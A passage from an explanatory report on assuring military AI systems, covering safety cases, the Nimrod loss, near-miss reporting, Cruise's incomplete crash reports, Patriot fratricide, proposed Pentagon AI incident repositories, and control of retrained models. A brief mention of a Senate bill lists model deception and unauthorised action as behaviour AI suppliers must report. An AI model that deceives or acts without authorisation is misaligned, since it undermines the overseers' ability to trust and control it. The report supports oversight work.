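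In 2023 Waymo described its own approach, in which it looks separately at hazards from the vehicle's design, the way it drives and the daily running of the service. Both companies published the structure of their argument but little of the evidence for it, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the claims are as poorly supported as the one about dusk in rain.

### General-purpose AI

AI companies have begun to write safety cases for general-purpose models. Google DeepMind, for example, said in 2025 that it would review a safety case before releasing a model that reached certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The main claim is often that the model cannot do something harmful, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence comes from tests in which experts try to make it do so.

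*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a safety case is harder to write for an AI system than for a railway signal. Developers discover what a model can do after they train it, and users may discover more after its release. There is often no correct answer to compare the model's output with, so developers argue that the model is no worse than the system it replaces. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that have built products on it. A military planning tool built on a commercial model would have the same problem, and its safety case could suddenly be out of date.

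*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes one safety-case structure for AI systems as different as a truck's recogniser and a large language model. It also covers the organisations and people around the technology.

### British and American defence practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires contractors to supply a safety case under its main safety standard, Def Stan 00-56. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. Contractors must also reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

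Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that the 2007 edition linked the amount of argument to the novelty of the system. A new brake for an ordinary truck is a familiar solution to a familiar problem, so it needs only a short safety case. With a driverless truck for use under enemy attack, both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar, so it needs more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny.

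In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a set of rules on dependable AI. The rules turn the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties that apply throughout a system's life, and require each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for AI. They supplement the safety standards, so a driverless truck would still need its safety case.

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, funded by the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, offer contractors more practical help. They cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, run-time monitors, learned sensors and changes to a system over time. Each comes with a list of likely doubts, some of which the team discussed at workshops with officials and foreign experts. The templates are meant to support engineers' own thinking, so merely filling in the blanks is not enough.

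Two of the laboratory's scientists also co-wrote *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). It describes a way to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use, given how often each kind of input occurs and how easily small changes to an input alter the classifier's answer. The team tried its methods on underwater vehicles and a ground vehicle. An estimate made this way could support a sub-claim about the truck's recogniser, but it would stop being valid once the enemy forced the truck to drive mostly at dusk in rain.

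American programmes produce much of the same material without the overall argument. Contractors carry out the tasks in MIL-STD-882E, testers report their results, and officials formally accept the remaining risks. The standard includes an optional report that sums up a system's hazards, but it doesn't require an argument that the evidence as a whole shows the system is safe enough. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) noted that this is not a safety-case regime, because developers must follow set procedures and can't choose their own form of argument.

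The American approach is easier to check because an inspector can see whether the contractor has done each task. But an official might receive a good test report, a complete hazard log and a clean cybersecurity assessment for the truck, none of which covers false road markings painted by the enemy.

### A proposal for US defence AI

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for the Pentagon's central AI office, describe a robot that passes two reviews. A security team looks for ordinary software flaws, and a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Both approve the robot without noticing that a specially designed patch in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. The framework is meant to close this kind of gap.

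One proposal is an "assurance case", which is broader than a safety case. Its top claim is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will do what it is meant to do without unacceptable risk throughout its service life. This suits military systems because a reviewer could see in one document whether engineers had made a truck safer for pedestrians but worse at making deliveries.

The process has three phases:

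1. **Prepare.** The programme describes the need, the system and its AI components, and writes the claims. It also decides what evidence it will need, and who will review and accept the case.
2. **Establish.** The programme tests the system, fixes what it finds and adds the results to the case. It repeats this until the people named in the plan accept the top claim.
3. **Maintain.** After fielding, the programme monitors the system, controls which versions are in use, and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

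The team intends for programmes to reuse the hazard analyses and test reports they already produce. They expect this to speed up fielding because separate offices would no longer ask for the same test in slightly different forms. That is plausible, but the paper reports no trial of the process.

The framework leaves each programme to set its own level of acceptable risk, choose its methods and decide who does which job. The team acknowledges that programmes will need more detail before they can use it. The framework also does not require reviewers to be independent of the programme, and it has no separate step in which engineers look for evidence against their own claims. These two omissions seem particularly important, and the loss of a British aircraft shows what can happen without either safeguard.

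### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay in the lower fuselage, where a hot-air pipe at around 400°C ignited it. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

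Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger back to about 1969, when the manufacturers fitted the first hot pipe. They added another in about 1979 and permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not cause enough concern. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". By then the air force was using its ageing Nimrods heavily, while the ministry was preoccupied with budget cuts and reorganisation. XV230 would probably have been out of service already if the replacement aircraft had not been late.

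British regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

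Haddon-Cave's executive summary describes how each organisation failed:

- BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, listed as hazard H73, was among them. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
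- The project team gave the job of managing the safety case to a fairly junior person and did not check BAE's work. When it dealt with the remaining hazards itself, it rated H73 as "tolerable".

Army Technology reported that the project team's leader later said the team had graded the explosion risk as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The American risk matrix in 882E does not protect against such a mistake. A catastrophic hazard falls from high risk to medium if someone changes its probability from "occasional" to "improbable".

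Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of those years and was by then older and used more heavily. People could easily make the same mistake with an autonomous system that has a long peacetime record.

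Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he said that military safety cases in general were too long and too hard to read, and gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. He also said that outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

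Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, and called them "invaluable" in the speech. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. It also recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in the work.

### The case against safety cases

Leveson, who developed STPA, is more critical of safety cases. She studied them after advising the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and later in the mailing-list discussion.

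Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to show that a truck is safe will look for clean test runs and explain away the failures. Reviewers have the same bias, especially when they read a well-organised argument for safety. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

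A second objection is that writing a safety case can displace the engineering. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees produce elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. The standard example is the Nimrod accident, which Haddon-Cave's investigation blamed on dangerous design, cost-cutting and a badly done safety case. Leveson goes too far in her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, when she writes that the investigation put the primary responsibility on the use of safety cases.

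Leveson also doubts that governments can afford enough expert reviewers, because the regulator has to understand whatever form of argument each company chooses. In her comparison of offshore oil oversight, Norway had about 100 people, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent, to check 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. The Pentagon, which has had trouble filling a ten-person AI oversight office, would face a similar shortage.

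Finally, she asks for proof that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who helped develop the method at York, concede that there is very little. They found almost no rigorous research on whether the money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, and described the published success stories as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that the same is true of most safety work, because accidents are rare and no company will develop the same aircraft twice to compare methods.

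They would like researchers to compare an explicit safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that DO-178C requires, by counting software-related safety events over five years of service. They suggest that a clearer argument could plausibly make little difference for ordinary wheel-brake software but prevent incidents with software that taxis an uncrewed aircraft by itself. They have not run this study and admit it would be expensive.

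### What the defenders reply

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but answers that a strong regulator has to challenge the safety case. He helped to develop Britain's offshore safety-case regime, so he has a stake in the dispute. He also points out that Leveson gave no source for her statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. His own evidence, a 2003 review of the British offshore rules, is modest. It found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions on cost and safety culture were more mixed.

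Leveson prefers detailed rules based on experience, as in civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry. For most equipment this is a strong argument, but it is much weaker for learned components, which aviation's software rules can't yet handle. Regulators would need years of experience with such systems before they could write good rules. Until then, a developer still has to justify its choices, and a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge.

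Andrew Rae, a safety researcher then at York, acknowledged a weakness in his own side's position in a reply to Leveson. He saw no reason why a properly written safety case should be worse than detailed rules, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently wrote them properly. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, and said that at some point one has to stop calling it a safe car.

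Hawkins tries to make good practice more likely by having engineers question the safety argument as they build it. Each time they add a level to the argument, they must look for serious reasons why it might be wrong and deal with those before going further. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Looking for counter-evidence, the engineers find that earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions, and they add that hazard while they can still change the design. They also record every doubt and how they resolved it, so that reviewers can see what they considered.

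The engineers remain biased even when they criticise their own work, so Hawkins adds an independent review. None of this proves that the method works, and Habli, Hawkins and Alexander acknowledge that an illustrative example can explain a method but not how well it performs in industry.

Small experiments could provide some of the evidence. Rae suggested testing which errors reviewers miss and whether an explicit argument helps them. The Pentagon could write a mock safety case for the supply truck, plant ten known faults in it, and give it to one group of reviewers. A second group would get only the test reports and hazard log, with the same faults. If the first group found fewer faults, the Pentagon would have good reason not to adopt safety cases.

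The remaining safeguard is to tie claims to measurements in service. The army could record each time a person stepped out ahead of the truck and how much room the truck had left when it stopped. If the truck failed to stop for more people than the safety case allowed, the claim would be false, however well the engineers had argued for it. The same idea might have helped with the Nimrod. The hot-air pipe on the other aircraft burst in November 2004, four months before the project team finished the safety case. If the case had tied H73 to the number of fuel leaks and burst pipes, the team would have found it much harder to justify a rating of "tolerable".

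## Reporting and investigating incidents and near misses

The army can compare the supply truck's record with its safety case only if someone reports each late stop. Most late stops will hurt nobody, so a tired operator can easily fail to report them. These are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. Near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so investigators can learn about those causes without waiting for an accident. US civil aviation has systematically collected reports of near misses for 50 years. The US military collects them too, but in separate systems that it did not design for AI.

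### How pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. The FAA still pays for the system. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use it, and NASA handles each report in much the same way:

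1. At least two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report, normally within three working days.
2. If it describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair.
3. They may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why.
4. They remove names and other identifying details, and send the part of the form with the reporter's name back as proof of filing.
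5. They add many of the reports to a public database.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a lack of competence, the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a good reason to report it promptly.

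NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976, and about 100,000 a year recently. Because reporting is voluntary, these numbers can't be used to calculate the risk of an accident. NASA warns that they give only a minimum for how often something happens. Suppose the army's truck operators have 400 near misses one year and report 10 per cent of them, then have 320 the next year and report 25 per cent. The number of reports doubles from 40 to 80 even though the trucks have become safer. A commander who treats the rise as bad news may discourage the operators from reporting.

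Recording near misses also does little good if nobody acts on the records. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had had data showing the danger for years but had not moved the helicopter route.

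### Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the US road regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has had a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving driverless vehicles or advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must report a crash even if the software handed over control at the last moment.

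At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag. They reported lesser crashes of driverless vehicles once a month. In June 2025 the agency extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driverless crashes that caused no more than $1,000 of property damage and met none of the other reporting criteria. A crash involving driver assistance no longer had to be reported merely because a vehicle needed towing.

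These changes save companies some paperwork, and many of the reports no longer required would have described scraped bumpers. But the order has never covered near misses. A company doesn't have to report that its robotaxi stopped a hand's width from a child, though it may have to report that a careless driver hit the robotaxi from behind at a red light.

Even compulsory reports leave out mileage, and companies can ask the agency to keep a crash's narrative and the software version confidential. Tesla withheld its narratives this way for years, so outsiders could see that a crash had happened but not what the software had done. Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. A car that automatically sends its data to the manufacturer will produce more reports than one that doesn't, even if both crash equally often.

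### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

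Cruise met several regulators the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The company's representatives planned to show the video without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the crash report it sent to the federal regulator under the standing order, and out of an updated report ten days later.

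Engineers needed the missing fact because it showed that every Cruise car followed a dangerous rule about what to do after a crash. Without it, the report described only a human driver who had knocked a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, which left Cruise little to fix. The company recalled all 950 of its cars in November to change how they behaved after a crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the chief executive resigned the following month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for the incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

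Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. Even on this generous account, from a firm Cruise was paying, a legal duty to report was not enough. The regulator also needed the original data and the power to punish a company for leaving things out. NASA's system protects pilots, and an individual who admits a slip can reasonably expect leniency. Promising companies the same protection would have made no sense here, because a contractor that conceals a design fault leaves every other user in danger.

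### What the US military already has

The Department of Defense sorts mishaps by how much damage or injury they cause. Under the thresholds that it adopted for fiscal year 2020, the main classes are:

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
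| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that costs time off work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Lesser injury that still needs recording |

The class largely determines how thoroughly the service investigates. This makes sense for engines and landing gear, but it can hide a serious problem with AI. The rule about destroyed aircraft excludes smaller drones, so a cheap drone that attacks the wrong target on a test range may fall into a low class or none. If the supply truck stops 70 centimetres from a soldier, it has caused no damage or injury, so the event is not a mishap. The system also excludes losses to enemy action.

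After a serious mishap, the service usually runs two investigations. Safety investigators look for the cause to prevent similar mishaps. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use that testimony to discipline anyone or to decide who pays for the damage. A legal investigation collects its own evidence, which commanders and courts can use. The safety investigators share facts such as photographs and flight data with it, but not the confidential statements or their own deliberations. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold such statements from a company that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

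Defence programmes could use this arrangement for AI almost unchanged. If a statement could end their career, an operator is unlikely to admit approving targets without looking at them, and an engineer is unlikely to admit that the team knew the recogniser was poor at dusk. The Air Force can also promise confidentiality to contractors' staff, who will often be the only people able to explain what a model did.

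Near misses get less consistent treatment. The Pentagon asked CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the military, to study how the department manages near-miss reports, how companies and other agencies use theirs, and what the department should change. In the study, published in October 2025, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues compared the data that different systems collect and spoke to 13 experts from outside the department who worked in health care and social assistance, retail, transport and warehousing, food services, and construction. The recommendations were to cover near-miss systems, data collection and analysis, and improvements such as changing training to address the precursors of near misses.

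The team also spoke to six military experts, each of whom knew a different system:

- the Army's general safety database;
- the Air Force's general safety database;
- an Air Force programme through which airmen report aviation safety concerns;
- a Navy system for bird strikes and other hazards;
- an Army system for malfunctions when dropping supplies and people by parachute;
- a Navy database on cranes.

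The parachute and crane systems show that the services can build a detailed reporting scheme for one kind of equipment, but none of the six schemes is specifically for AI or autonomous systems. If a recogniser made the same error in an Army truck and a Navy boat, the two reports could end up in different databases, with nobody responsible for connecting them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can track aircraft and missiles, classify them and fire at them with little human involvement. It has no learned components, but its errors in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are among the best public evidence of how an automated weapon fails in war. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar, though nobody was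 hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado and published a summary in 2004. The Patriot had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because the designers had based them on weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed without warning the crew. The Patriot battery had also not loaded one of the sets of codes for recognising friendly aircraft.

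The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its soldiers could not easily check with headquarters or see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the soldiers had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

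The board traced the deaths to the transponder and also to the classification criteria, the training, the missing equipment, and the rules for opening fire. An investigator who looked only for a broken part would have found the transponder and might have stopped there. Most of the other causes were hazards that arise when every part works as designed, the kind car makers look for under their SOTIF standard.

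The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a short summary in 2005. It found that the Patriot had done well against ballistic missiles. But friendly aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while the enemy had launched only a handful of missiles, so even a tiny rate of misidentifying friendly aircraft was dangerous. The panel recommended giving operators more control over how a battery works.

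The panel also noted that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had made sure the problem was fixed. Those exercises had produced repeated near misses with simulated missiles, so the Army, like the FAA before the Washington collision, had the evidence it needed before anyone died.

### The repository that Congress has considered

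In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's AI provisions draw largely on a bill by two senior Democrats and include substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly. The House Armed Services Committee considered a similar programme. Leaders of the Senate committee released a negotiated text of the bill on December 8, 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The details below come from the earlier proposals, and the final law may differ.

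Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), describes a repository most clearly. The department would have to record malfunctions that affect the use of force, unexpected behaviour, and breakdowns between operators and machines. It would also have to record every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Under that rule, the Army would have had to report each time a Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile in an exercise, even if the crew held fire.

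The bill would require the department to model its reporting on aviation's where practicable and to share lessons across the services. Congress would get a classified briefing at least every six months.

The programme proposed in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would cover all the department's AI, from development and testing to use in the field. An official would sort each incident by whether it needs a response locally, from the programme, or from the whole department. For incidents that need a department-wide response, the department would need a written plan and proof that the fixes were in place before anyone continued to use the system. The department would send Congress an unclassified annual report, with a classified annex if necessary.

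The House draft is stronger on getting people to report. It calls for "non-punitive" reporting and protects service members, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith. But *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft bars the department only from punishing someone "on the basis of that report alone". An official who found a second reason could still cancel a contract. The FAA's promise to pilots is also narrow, but the FAA defines exactly who qualifies.

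The secretary of defense would run both proposed systems, so an airman would be reporting to the organisation that decides on promotions. The FAA, by contrast, brought in NASA in 1976 as an outside body to receive its reports. The department could get some of the same benefit by having a research centre receive the reports and remove the names. This would be easier to arrange now than it was then, because NASA has already worked out the procedure.

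The House definition of an incident may also be too broad, because it includes events that materially degrade a system's performance or reliability. Suppose 20 supply trucks make two round trips a day and pass 50 people on each. If the recogniser misses 1.4 per cent of them, there will be 28 misses a day, or about 10,000 a year. Nearly all would be harmless, because most people stand beside the road. The army could log these misses automatically and ask operators to report only more serious events, such as any stop that leaves less than two metres to spare.

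### Why learning is harder in the military

Classification keeps useful reports away from the people who need them. An enemy could use an account of how jamming confused the truck, so the army has good reason to keep it secret. But a contractor that uses the same recogniser in another vehicle may never hear about the fault. The public hears even less. It learned of a crash in a Navy test off California from Reuters in August 2025, rather than from an official report. One uncrewed boat had stalled, and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck.

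Investigators can reduce this problem by writing two versions of their report. A finding such as "the recogniser discards a person's track when the label changes" can probably be unclassified, or at least available to every programme that uses the software. The type of jamming that triggered the fault, and where it happened, can go in a classified annex.

Contractors' secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a company may regard its training data and model as its most valuable property. The House draft calls for a way to get timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. Brown warns that contractors may become less willing to share unfinished models if the government must report their weaknesses. Wiley Rein advises contractors, but the concern is realistic. The army will have the most bargaining power before it buys the truck, so the contract should specify which data the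 company must hand over after an incident and how quickly.

The Senate committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further for the largest AI suppliers. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours of learning about an acute national security risk, including the theft of a model or worrying behaviour such as deception or unauthorised action. The bill applies to companies that both have AI contracts of at least $100 million and either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate October bill that would also set a 72-hour limit for incidents such as theft, but would allow seven days for worrying behaviour. Both bills are mainly about security, and a small company that makes a truck's recogniser could fall outside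 them.

Combat losses often leave no evidence of their cause. If a truck does not come back, a mine may have destroyed it, or the driving software may have stopped it in the open where a drone could hit it. Units will tend to blame the enemy, which keeps the loss out of the mishap system. Suppose the army loses 20 trucks, recovers five wrecks and finds that software contributed to two of those five losses. Software could then have contributed to anywhere from 10 per cent of all 20 losses, if it played no part in the other 15, to 85 per cent, if it played a part in all of them. The five wrecks may not be typical, because trucks that stopped deep in enemy territory are probably the hardest to recover.

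The truck could send a short record of its last few seconds whenever it has a signal, and store the rest in a protected recorder. Investigators should also be able to write "cause unknown", because a form that offers only "enemy action" and "malfunction" would force them to guess in unclear cases and make the statistics misleading.

Unnoticed errors may be the hardest problem for incident reporting. A pilot who almost hits a mountain knows it, but an analyst whose software fails to mark a missile launcher in a drone video sees an ordinary field and has nothing to report. After an air strike, nobody may ever visit the site to check whether the vehicle it hit was military.

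Someone therefore has to look for errors. Analysts could check a random sample of the software's output, including scenes in which it found nothing. If they review 1,000 video clips that the software marked as empty and find vehicles in ten, the software has probably missed vehicles in about 1 per cent of all such clips. Cases in which an operator overrules the software are also worth recording, whoever turns out to be right. Continuous monitoring tools can find other errors, but someone still has to establish the correct answer.

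### What a minimal record should hold

Many incident forms require a long narrative but leave out the details an engineer needs to reproduce the event. For AI, the most important detail is the exact software version, since the army may have updated a truck's software twice before anyone reads the report. The committee's Senate bill includes some useful items in its 72-hour notices, such as separate dates for when an incident happened and when the company discovered it. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to record target selection, decision logic and the operators' actions.

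A record for the supply truck could be as short as this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | The truck stopped 70 centimetres from a soldier who had stepped out 25 metres ahead |
| Actual and possible harm | None, but it could have killed the soldier |
| When it happened and when someone noticed | 6:40 p.m. on May 3; noticed in the logs on May 5 |
| Versions and settings | Recogniser 4.2, driving software 7.1, standard settings |
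| Conditions | Dusk, rain, wet gravel, 40 km/h; inside the operating domain |
| What the model reported | "Bush" for 0.3 seconds, then "person" |
| What the software and people did | The truck braked once the label changed; the operator was watching another truck |
| Enemy interference | No sign of jamming; camouflage unknown |
| Suspected cause, and how sure the investigator is | Late recognition; fairly sure |
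| Amount of use | The unit's trucks made 310 trips that month, 22 of them at dusk in rain |
| Where the original data is | Camera and lidar recordings, held by the unit for a year |
| Action taken | No trips at dusk in rain until testers have repeated the event |

The truck can record most of these fields automatically, so the operator only has to describe what happened and add anything the sensors missed. Recording the amount of use is worth the small extra effort because neither NASA nor the road regulator collects it, and it lets the army work out how often near misses happen per trip in each kind of weather.

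Testers can then recreate the event on a track. At 40 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 3.3 metres to the 21 metres the truck normally needs to stop, which matches the 70 centimetres left. If the truck stops about as close to the dummy, the investigator has probably found the cause. If it stops much earlier, something else went wrong that evening, perhaps a worn brake or a muddy camera, and the investigation should stay open.

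## Software updates and monitoring after fielding

Once testers have confirmed that late recognition caused the truck to stop 70 centimetres from a soldier, the contractor can collect more pictures of people in rain at dusk and retrain the recogniser. The new version will probably do better in those conditions. But the army's test results all came from the old version, and nobody can tell which of them still hold by inspecting the new one.

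### How retraining can undo earlier results

When a programmer corrects a fault in ordinary code, other engineers can see which lines changed and which functions depend on them, and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a neural network usually changes nearly all of its weights, so it may get worse at something it used to do well, such as recognising people in bright sunlight. Engineers can reduce such losses by freezing some weights or mixing old pictures with the new ones, but they still have to test for them.

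An update can raise a recogniser's average score and still make it miss people whom the old version found. Suppose the old version finds 9,500 of the 10,000 people in a set of test pictures and the new one finds 9,600. The new version may have found 300 people whom the old one missed, and missed 200 whom the old one found. If most of those 200 are soldiers in camouflage, the army is probably worse off with the update. Testers therefore have to compare the versions picture by picture.

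Testers check each update with a regression test set, a collection of cases that every new version must pass before release. The truck's set might include scenes from the hazard analysis, recordings of every near miss and a sample from each combination of light and weather. Computers can replay thousands of recordings overnight, while 299 track runs take about 75 hours. However, recordings mainly test recognition. If the new version would have braked earlier than the old one did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the truck would have seen, so testers need a simulator or a track to check the braking.

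Developers who can see the test set tend to tune their model to it. In its 2024 manual on operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense requires testers to keep a separate test set that they never share with developers. This set should grow over time and include examples unlike the training data.

### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device makers can get updates approved in advance by submitting a plan with a new device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain: a list of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA issued a new version of this guidance in August 2025.

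The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. A maker might retrain the model on new data from the same kind of patient, or adapt it to another make of scanner. The plan must also make clear whether software will install the changes automatically, how often they will happen, and whether every hospital will get the same version. An army could apply the same approach to the truck:

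| Proposed change | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the recogniser on more pictures of people at dusk in rain | Yes |
| Use a new make of camera that produces similar pictures | Yes, if the plan lists this change and how to test it |
| Drive in snow, which the operating domain excludes | Probably not, because this extends the approved use |
| Use the recogniser to find targets for a gun | No, because this is a new use |

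For each change, the maker sets the pass mark in advance and tests on data kept out of training. It must check that the change works and has not harmed anything else. The FDA also asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If the army compared each new recogniser only with the previous version, and let it miss one more person in 100, ten updates could each pass while the miss rate rose by ten percentage points.

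If a change fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new FDA review, and so will a planned change that the maker did not test as promised. Changing the plan itself generally needs a review too. Without these limits, a company could rewrite the pass mark after seeing the results, and the plan would not constrain it.

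### Updating vehicles already on the road

UN Regulation No. 156, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires a car maker to have a system for managing software updates, and government approval authorities audit that system. Before each update, the maker must check whether it affects anything the authorities approved and, if so, contact them. The maker must also record which software each vehicle runs, protect updates from tampering, and tell the user what an update does. If installation fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

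Most of this would suit the supply truck, which might lose its radio link halfway through an update. But the regulation does not explain how to test a retrained network, so an army would also need something like the FDA's protocol.

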